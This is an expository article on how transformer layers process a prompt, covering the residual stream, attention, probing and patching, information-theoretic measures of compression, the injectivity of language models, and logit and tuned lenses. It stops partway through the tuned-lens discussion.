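# How transformer layers store and transform query information on the way to a prediction

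## From a prompt to a distribution over next tokens

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Chat assistants and coding agents produce their output by repeatedly computing this distribution, picking a token from it, and appending the token to the text. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that sends vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), is a typical mid-sized transformer, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Anyone with the weights can write down every multiplication in such a stack, but that doesn't explain what the layers have learned to do with a question on its way to an answer. One family of hypotheses holds that the earlier layers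 condense the prompt and the later layers unpack the condensed version into an output.

### One prompt, followed through the layers

Suppose a model receives this text:

```
sentence: a warm and funny film
sentiment: positive
sentence: dull from start to finish
sentiment: negative
sentence: I would gladly see it again
sentiment:
```

This prompt uses the format of the film-review prompts in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025). The two labelled reviews are demonstrations. The third review and the unfilled "sentiment:" after it are the query, the part the model has to answer. A capable model answers "positive" without any change to its weights, which is why researchers call the ability in-context learning.

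A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, about 35 in this case, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector per vocabulary entry, and each position in the prompt starts with its token's vector. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a second vector that encodes the position; many newer ones encode position during attention instead.

At this point the vector at the last position encodes a colon and hardly anything else. After the final layer, the vector at the same position has to yield a high score for "positive". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the first layer's vector generally holds little more than the identity of the current token, and the last layer's vector gives the prediction after a single matrix multiplication. Whatever the model extracts from the three reviews must therefore reach the colon's position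 between those layers.

The layers change each vector only by adding to it. The running sum at one token position is the residual stream, and its value after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ is the hidden state $h_\ell^t$. Each layer adds two terms, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network (often called an MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the rule in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. For a single position it comes to

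$$a_\ell^t = h_{\ell-1}^t + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\left(h_{\ell-1}^1,\dots,h_{\ell-1}^t\right), \qquad h_\ell^t = a_\ell^t + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\left(a_\ell^t\right).$$

Real models also rescale the vectors inside each layer, a step that this notation leaves out. Applying the rule $L$ times shows that the final hidden state is the embedding plus everything that any layer has added at that position:

$$h_L^t = h_0^t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\mathrm{Attn}_\ell\left(h_{\ell-1}^1,\dots,h_{\ell-1}^t\right) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\left(a_\ell^t\right)\right].$$

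Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write that this additive structure ensures that information survives from layer to layer. "Ensures" is too strong, because a layer can add a vector that cancels part of what is already there. But cancelling takes a specific update, so a large number of layers does not by itself imply that information about the prompt is lost.

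Attention is the only part of a layer that moves anything between positions. Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives an attention query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for each position. (The attention query shares nothing but its name with the query in the prompt.) The head then compares the attention query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

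$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the attention query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives an example with three positions, where the last position assigns them weights of 30.9, 44.0 and 25.1 percent, so only about a quarter of what the head adds there comes from the last token itself. In the film prompt, the same arithmetic lets a head at the final colon bring in information from "gladly", or from the label "positive" twenty-odd tokens earlier.

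The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it several times longer, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(a) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 a + b_1) + b_2.$$

The feed-forward part applies the same weights at every position and uses only the information at that position. If attention has brought "gladly" and "see it again" together at one position, the feed-forward part can combine them into something like approval, but it cannot bring in either phrase from elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward parts transform features and often supply stored facts.

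After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. In GPT-2 and some other models this is the embedding matrix over again, as Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, so that the same table of vectors serves for input and output. The multiplication yields one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. In the notation of Lombardo and colleagues, with $T$ for the last position,

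$$p(x_{T+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L^T)\right),$$

where LN is the normalisation. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times its probability. For the film prompt the interesting part of the result is the label distribution, the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", although the softmax also assigns some probability to every other token in the vocabulary.

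### Why the last position decides

On the right-hand side of that formula, the weights are fixed and only the vector $h_L^T$ varies with the prompt. Two prompts with the same final state at the last position would therefore get identical distributions, however different their texts. The final states at the other 34 or so positions don't enter the formula. Each is used to predict the token after its own position, which the prompt already contains. For example, the state at the first "sentiment:" is used to predict the first label.

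The last position can do this job because attention lets each position receive information from earlier positions but not later ones. The prediction of token $j+1$ therefore depends only on tokens up to $j$, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states. In the film prompt, only the final colon can draw on the entire text, from the first review to the last, unlabeled "sentiment:".

This holds only for the final layer. Halfway through the layers, the vector at the last position does not determine the prediction by itself, because attention in the remaining layers can still bring in information from other positions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts with two classes and up to twelve demonstrations, much like the film example, in three base models of three to four billion parameters. In its account, each label token becomes a slot in a small memory inside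 the prompt, with the class of the preceding sentence as its key and the identity of the label as its value. If so, part of the information needed for the answer stays at the two label tokens until a head at the last position retrieves it, and an experimenter who looked only at the final colon in the middle layers would miss it.

### The hypothesis as three claims

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models*, proposed that models compress their input into a "task space" and then decompress the relevant part at key moments to generate the output. They worked with emotion-labelled dialogues, and their task space has one direction for each emotion. They reasoned that, if the proposal is right, the mutual information between the hidden states and the original input should fall from layer to layer, while the mutual information between the hidden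 states and the direction of the correct emotion should rise. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, describe a similar pattern in which early layers distil the task from the demonstrations into a compact representation and later layers apply it to the query. In their example, the query "c" calls for "d" after the demonstrations a→b and b→c, but for "C" after a→A and b→B.

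These similar-sounding proposals differ in what is condensed and where it is unpacked, so evidence for one does not automatically support the other. In the film prompt, Yang and colleagues would look for a condensed state that amounts to "this reviewer liked the film", while Jiang and colleagues would look for one that amounts to "label reviews by sentiment". Jiang and colleagues place the unpacking in the later layers of a single pass, whereas Yang and colleagues tracked it over successive generated tokens.

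The architecture doesn't force either kind of condensing. Hidden states have the same width at every layer, and every position keeps its own vector to the end. Jiang and colleagues likewise note, when comparing the pattern to encoder-decoder models, that the models they study have no explicit bottleneck layer. Any condensing must therefore be learned in training, and only measurement can show whether it happens.

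The hypothesis is easier to test as three claims, each of which could fail while the others hold.

The condensation claim is that the earlier layers bring the prompt into a more compact form. This could mean that the hidden states carry fewer bits of information about the prompt, that they occupy fewer directions, or that they are closer together for prompts with the same task. A model might do any one of these without the others. On any of these measures, a value that stays flat or rises through the earlier layers, or begins to fall only in the last few layers, would count against the claim. A fall that also appears in a network with random weights would suggest that it comes from the architecture or the measure rather than from anything the model learned.

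The sufficiency claim says that the condensed state carries the information needed for the answer. Condensation alone does not guarantee this, since a model could compress the third review to its length and grammar and drop the reviewer's opinion. The most telling evidence comes from intervening on the state. If an experimenter moves it into another prompt's computation and the answer does not change accordingly, or erases it and the answer survives, the state was not doing what the hypothesis requires. A strong version of the claim, in which one vector at the last position holds everything, is hard to defend if later layers still fetch something essential from other positions. The label slots in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* are evidence of such fetching. A weaker version, which counts the states at all positions together as the condensed form, is compatible with this evidence but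 predicts less.

According to the conversion claim, the later layers turn the condensed state into probabilities over answers. The claim would fail if the answer were already settled before those layers begin, or if they mostly collected new material from the prompt, which would be further reading rather than conversion. Dar and colleagues report earlier observations that the last layers often barely update the residual stream, so the final prediction forms before them. This counts against versions of the claim that put the conversion at the very end of the stack, but less against those that start it around the middle. Some of the evidence on timing comes from lenses, which turn an intermediate hidden state into scores over the vocabulary.

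### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. For the film prompt, one could collect the states at the final colon from a thousand such prompts, train a linear classifier to tell positive queries from negative ones, and test it on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can use, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for the classifier.

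Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Take two prompts that differ only in the third review, one favourable and one hostile: if copying the state at the final colon in layer 20 flips the answer, that state carries the difference between the reviews. The size of the effect is the change in some score $M$ of the output, such as the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative":

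$$s = M\left(\text{normal run}\right) - M\left(\text{run with the copied state}\right).$$

Ablation removes part of a model's computation and measures how much its performance drops. The experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, or deletes a single direction $w$ from a hidden state $h$ by setting $\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$. A large drop shows that the model relied on the removed part. However, Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop does not prove the part was unused, because a second copy or another pathway may have compensated for its removal.

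Patching can refute a claim about stages. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, tested the prediction that GPT-2 detects emotionally loaded words in its early layers and works out their context, such as negation or sarcasm, in its middle layers. Patching in all 12 layers confirmed that detection happens early, in layers 0 to 3, but context took effect mainly in layers 8 to 11. If a review in the film prompt read "not a good film", a model like this would not yet have a correct summary of it in its middle layers. GPT-2 is small and old, so the result shows more about how to test such claims than about where current models handle negation.

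Probes cannot provide that kind of confirmation or refutation, because a probe's weights are not part of the model. Later layers may not respond to the direction the probe finds, and the information may be left over from earlier processing.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used all of these tools on one problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet deleting the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4. Patching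 located the decisive step in the second layer's attention. Copying in a clean state just before this step repaired none of the damage, while copying one in just after it repaired all of it. However, further interventions on attention queries and keys indicated that the decodable depth directions help to steer that attention. These results come from models with only two layers and one head per layer.

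The gap appears in full-sized models too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that encode which broader category a concept belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, this relation was often reasonably easy to decode, but changing the hidden state along those directions had only a weak effect on the predicted words. Both decoding the relation and changing the predictions worked relatively well in two smaller Llama models.

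In one setting of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer on 73.9 percent of the trials where the model output a wrong one. This does not establish that the model lost the answer in the last step. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample, in which a probe is right on every error although the last step loses no information about the answer. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the final state equal $Z$, and let the logits be 0 for answer 0 and $Z-2$ for answer 1. The logit for answer 1 is then either −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model outputs 0 every time. A probe of the state is right whenever the model is wrong, but so is a classifier that sees only the logits, because the logit for answer 1 is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$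 is 1.

They also ran the comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B, with prompts that pair six names with six tasks and then ask for one name's task. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, a decoder of the final state did not detectably outperform a decoder of the logits (difference in log loss −0.007, 95 percent interval −0.179 to 0.162). But the decoders were weak, with 20 training examples per class, and could have missed a modest loss of information.

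## Do the layers lose information about the prompt?

In nearly all cases, an exact count of the bits that a transformer's hidden states carry about the prompt stays the same from layer to layer. Some estimates fall because the measurement includes some rounding or noise. Whether the condensation claim is literally true, with hidden states carrying fewer bits about the prompt at every layer, therefore depends on how one counts the bits.

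### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

The entropy of a random variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Take eight versions of the film prompt that differ only in the third review, four of them favourable and four hostile, and let each be equally likely. The entropy is then $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions single out one of the eight. The mutual information between the prompt $X$ and some representation $Z$ is the part of this uncertainty that $Z$ removes:

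$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z),$$

where $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows $Z$. A representation that differs for all eight prompts carries 3 bits. One that reveals only whether the reviewer liked the film leaves four candidates, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and so carries 1 bit. One that is the same for all eight carries none.

Mutual information does not depend on the format of $Z$. Any reversible scrambling of a representation leaves it unchanged, however hard the scrambled version would be to read. It also obeys the data processing inequality: if a system computes $Z_2$ from $Z_1$ alone, $Z_2$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Z_1$ does. Let $Z_\ell$ stand for the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$. Each layer works only on the output of the layer before it, so

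$$H(X) \ge I(X;Z_1) \ge I(X;Z_2) \ge \dots \ge I(X;Z_L).$$

From one layer to the next, the information in the full set of states can stay level or fall, but it cannot rise.

### The information bottleneck and its critics

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code for $X$ that preserves as much information as possible about a second variable $Y$. The best code minimises

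$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of losing a bit about $Y$. In the example, let $Y$ be the reviewer's verdict, which accounts for 1 of the 3 bits. A code that identifies the exact prompt scores $3-\beta$, a code that keeps only the verdict scores $1-\beta$, and a code that keeps nothing scores 0. For any $\beta$ above 1, the code that keeps only the verdict wins. The objective thus gives a precise meaning to the idea of condensing the prompt while keeping what the answer needs.

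Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed judging every layer of a neural network by how well it keeps information about the label while discarding as much as it can about its input. If a layer loses information about the label, no later layer can restore it. Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that a network must compress its input to generalise to new examples.

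Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for the effect in small networks. The networks sorted the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits into two classes, using layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values within a bin as identical. The layers first gained information about the label, then spent most of the training time losing information about the input. These two phases describe how a network changes during training, not what happens to one input as it passes through a trained network.

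Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the compression phase again. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They found the same contrast in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

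They traced the cause in a network with a single hidden neuron, which computes $h=\tanh(wX)$ from a normally distributed input. While the weight $w$ is small, all values of $h$ lie near zero and fall into a few bins. As $w$ grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. Once $w$ is very large, nearly all values of $h$ are close to −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. But tanh is invertible, so the exact value of $h$ identifies the input at every stage, and the drop comes from the binning, which is not part of the network.

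Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) generalized the objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. In a network without randomness and with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, the true mutual information between input and layer is infinite if the input is continuous and, for almost all weights, equals the input's entropy if the input is discrete. When they made the bins small enough in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the curves converged to a constant 12 bits, the entropy of 4,096 equally likely inputs.

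The falling estimates did reflect a real change, though. During training, the states of inputs from the same class moved closer together, until many shared a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues made this measurable by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron. States closer together than the noise then become hard to tell apart, so mutual information is finite and can change. Moderate noise hardly affected performance, with a digit classifier making about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In these noisy networks, mutual information fell in some cases and not in others, but it always followed the degree of clustering.

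Saxe and colleagues also found that when only some of the input dimensions mattered for the task, the hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant ones, even though its total information about the input went up. This loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate later phase. They found no evident causal link between compression and generalisation, since networks could do either without the other.

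### Why different prompts almost never share a state

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to final states at the last position is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts share a state. This holds even though normalisation discards the length of a vector and attention averages many positions into one. The theorem covers models with a finite vocabulary and context length whose initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that two different prompts share a state is zero.

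The proof fixes two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

A collision is a zero of $g$. Matrix multiplication, softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. Combinations of such functions are also real-analytic, so $g$ is too.

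A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane. If a model with a single weight $\theta$ maps one prompt to $\theta^2$ and another to $2\theta$, the two outputs are equal only at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=2$. A weight drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either value.

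To show that $g$ is not zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off all the layers, which leaves the last state as the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If they differ earlier, we can set a single attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs and copies its identity. The weights that make $s$ and $s'$ collide therefore occupy no volume in the space of weights. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the same holds for all pairs together, and random initial weights avoid every collision with probability one.

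The probability of a collision remains zero after each step of gradient descent. A step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map gives the factor by which the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. It is real-analytic and not identically zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Elsewhere, a step can distort a region of weights that has positive volume, but it cannot reduce that volume to zero.

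Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code. Of the about 5 billion pairs, none was closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$ at any layer. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and compared all the resulting states. They found no collisions among these 343 billion pairs per model either.

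They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, this takes at most $T\times V$ trials, and the algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order took more than an hour.

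This demonstration is weaker than it may appear, because each state only has to identify its own token once the earlier tokens are known. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm that uses only the last state.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, again using the states at all positions. They adjusted a continuous vector until it produced the right hidden state, then looked for a matching token nearby. Their standard configuration recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token web prompts exactly, and one with more steps and a wider choice of candidates recovered 97.5 percent. SIPIT recovered 100 percent and was at least 27 times faster. The slower method made most of its errors on common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, and recovered content words almost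 perfectly. Some tokens are therefore much harder to extract than others, even though injectivity guarantees that a right answer exists.

### Rounding, noise and very small differences

The theorem treats weights as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision, and the finitely many values they can store form a set of measure zero. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore doesn't cover any model that runs on a computer, and only the collision tests connect it to real models. The proof also requires analytic activation functions. ReLU isn't analytic because it has a sharp corner at zero, though Nikolaou and colleagues report that the functions in modern language models are. The theorem as stated covers plain gradient descent and its mini-batch versions, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the steps.

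Coarser rounding has so far caused few collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues stored each weight of three models in 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the hidden states themselves is a harsher test because it can merge two states directly. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, 8-bit rounding of the hidden states produced no collisions in large sets of prompts, and 4-bit rounding produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

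If prompts are long enough, some must share the same hidden state at a single position. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 128,000, which is about 17 bits per token, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible sequences than possible states. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so this limit may never matter for real text, but it shows that exact injectivity is a property of the idealised model.

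Two states can also differ by too little for the difference to be useful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states for the two closest of the 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart after the first layer. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.008, so rounding could erase a gap of 0.001, depending on how large the vectors' entries are.

If the eight film prompts all produce different states at every layer, the state identifies the prompt, and the mutual information is 3 bits after every layer. The layer-to-layer fall that Yang and colleagues predicted for their emotion task can't occur in the exact mutual information, so any fall in an estimate must come from the estimator.

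A claim that the layers compress information therefore has to rely on noise, finite precision or the difficulty of extraction. Suppose each state is a single number. In an early layer, the eight prompts sit at the whole numbers from 0 to 7. In a later layer, the favourable ones sit at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and the hostile ones at 1, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003. The exact mutual information is 3 bits in both layers. If random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction blurs every value, an observer can still tell all eight prompts apart in the early layer. In the later layer, the observer can tell little more than whether the review is favourable, and the information drops to just over 1 bit. Goldfeld and colleagues described this kind of clustering. It would not prove that the model had lost the wording of the reviews, because a still later layer without such noise could amplify a difference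 of 0.001.

### One position can gain information while the layer does not

The data processing inequality applies to the states at all positions taken together, but not to the state at the final colon alone, because attention keeps adding information from other positions. Before the first layer, the vector at the colon is identical for all eight prompts, provided the reviews have the same number of tokens, so it carries 0 bits about which prompt was given. After the first layer, it can carry all 3 bits. In an idealised injective model it does, because a transformer cut off after one layer is still a transformer and the theorem applies to it.

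The separation between the states can still grow after that. For the closest pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the distance rose from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Part of this increase may only reflect longer vectors, because Nikolaou and colleagues did not scale the distances. A measurement at the last position alone can thus rise with depth without contradicting the inequality, and a fall there would not show that the other positions had lost information.

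Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, tested how much text one can get back from a single last-position state. They trained a small network, the adapter, to turn this state into input vectors for a second language model, which then wrote out its reconstruction of the text. The adapter learned from 640,000 Wikipedia passages, and the test used 1,000 others of 16 tokens each. With Llama-3.1-8B as the second model, the best layer of each model gave these results, on scales from 0 to 1:

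| Model that read the text | Best layer | Overlap in single words | Overlap in word pairs | Match in topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

About half of the wording and nearly all of the topic could be recovered. Individual words were harder to recover from longer passages, but the meaning was less affected. Grammatical structure was easiest to recover from early-to-middle layers, and meaning from middle-to-late layers. This fits a version of the condensation claim in which the last position gradually replaces information about the text's form with information about its content.

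The state may still contain the half of the words that the adapter failed to recover. Sixteen tokens amount to at most 272 bits, a tiny fraction of what 4,096 numbers can hold, and recovery kept improving with more training data, though with diminishing returns. The scores may also overstate how much can be recovered from the state, because a fluent language model can guess common words without it. Zhao and colleagues checked for this and concluded that the reconstructions relied mainly on the state. Their results therefore show how much a trained decoder can extract. An injective model can still compress a prompt in the sense that such a decoder recovers only part of it.

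### Compression over the course of training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, brought the bottleneck analysis to full-sized language models. Fixed bins become unmanageable for vectors with thousands of entries, so they used a softer version. They scaled each hidden state $z$ to length one and compared it with 100 random directions $w_1,\dots,w_{100}$. A softmax then turned the comparisons into a soft assignment,

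$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon\right)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ controls how sharp the assignment is. Averaging these assignments over many texts gives a distribution over the 100 directions, whose entropy is high when the states point in many directions. Subtracting the average entropy among states that share an input token gives an estimate of the information about that token. The same calculation with the following token gives the information about the output. To include context, they repeated the analysis with sequences of two, three and four tokens in place of single ones.

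Soft assignment blurs small differences, as bins and added noise do, so the entropy estimate can fall even in a perfectly injective model. The estimate also cannot exceed 6.6 bits, the maximum entropy of a distribution over 100 directions. Conklin and colleagues use the estimates for comparisons on a fixed sample of 10,000 web texts and do not claim to measure the true entropy of the states.

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints that OLMo2's developers saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output first rose. Then, as the prediction loss levelled off, information about the input token slowly fell while information about the output held steady. The model thus approached the simplified bound the researchers use, at which it holds one bit about the output for each bit about the input. For longer token sequences, information about both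 the input and the output fell as the loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model oscillated and drifted away from the bound.

Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to compress. The Pythia models complicate this, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both the expansion and compression phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The researchers attribute the difference to Pythia's much smaller training set.

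They also compared finished open-weight models from six families, which were close together near the bound. Across 47 of them, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with average benchmark performance at 0.52. Input information alone correlated at −0.38, and output information alone did not correlate significantly. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations do not establish that compression improves performance.

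None of this shows that a prompt loses information from layer to layer. Conklin and colleagues averaged their estimates over all layers, which gives one pair of numbers per checkpoint. Estimates that rise with depth, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, have the same average as estimates that fall, such as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The input variable in their study is a token or a short run of tokens, so the estimates also provide little evidence about what happens to a whole question.

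### The cost of coding deeper states

In some networks, deeper layers make their inputs harder to recover. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, studied nine convolutional networks, which classify images by applying small filters to local patches. They tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of the networks, among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance in the first layer but only 10 to 40 percent in the last.

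Information loss depended more consistently on a layer's width than on its depth. When a layer's output was wide enough to hold the main directions of the input, the decoder recovered almost everything, even late in the network. Pretrained layers differed from random ones in ways that varied by architecture. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so it does not lose information by narrowing.

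de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, measured a related quantity in transformers. They wanted to run the first layers of a model on one device and the rest on another, which requires sending the hidden states between them in as few bits as possible. They trained codecs for this purpose, with a penalty for the number of bits and another for the loss in prediction quality. Rate-distortion theory studies this trade-off between the length of a code and the damage it does.

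After layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, 150 bits per token were enough to match the predictions of the uncompressed model, which uses 12,288. Most of the numerical detail in these states is therefore unnecessary for predicting the next token. Deeper layers needed more bits for the same prediction quality. The number needed also rose with depth in Pythia 160M and in an image transformer, but it fell in ResNet 34, a convolutional network.

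The rising cost does not violate the data processing inequality, which is a limit on the information in the states, while a real codec can only use the statistical patterns it is able to model. For a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, the shortest average code for a rounded state $\hat Z$ has the length

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(\hat Z) = \inf_{g\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 g(\hat Z)\right],$$

which equals the ordinary entropy only if the family contains the true distribution. Otherwise it is larger. De Andrade and colleagues found that the hidden states of transformers spread over a greater volume with depth, so that a code with fixed rounding steps needs more bits. The states also became more complex by a measure of how hard their distribution is to learn.

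Stretching can increase the number of bits needed to write down a state even if its content stays the same, so a state that takes more bits does not necessarily hold more information. The language models in these experiments were also very small by current standards. Within those limits, the result is evidence against the version of the condensation claim in which hidden states take fewer and fewer bits to write down from layer to layer.

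## Reading a prediction out of an intermediate layer

Researchers use lenses to find out which answer a hidden state favours, which counting bits does not reveal. A lens applied to the hidden state at the final colon of the film prompt, halfway through the model, scores and ranks every token in the vocabulary, perhaps with "positive" near the top. The three main lenses often give different rankings for the same state because they measure different things.

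### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Each lens replaces all the layers after layer $\ell$ with something much simpler. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, simply leaves them out. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to the intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell^t)\right).$$

Since layers only add to the residual stream, this amounts to setting every later update to zero. The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if it stopped after layer $\ell$.

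Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain why this can go wrong. The later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the unembedding may depend on that average. The directions along which hidden states vary also drift, differing more between layers that are further apart. So a middle layer may store "positive" along a direction that the unembedding doesn't connect with that token.

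In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's own predictions. The KL divergence between the two averages, which would be zero if they were identical, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence is only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes.

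Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell^t + b_\ell)\right).$$

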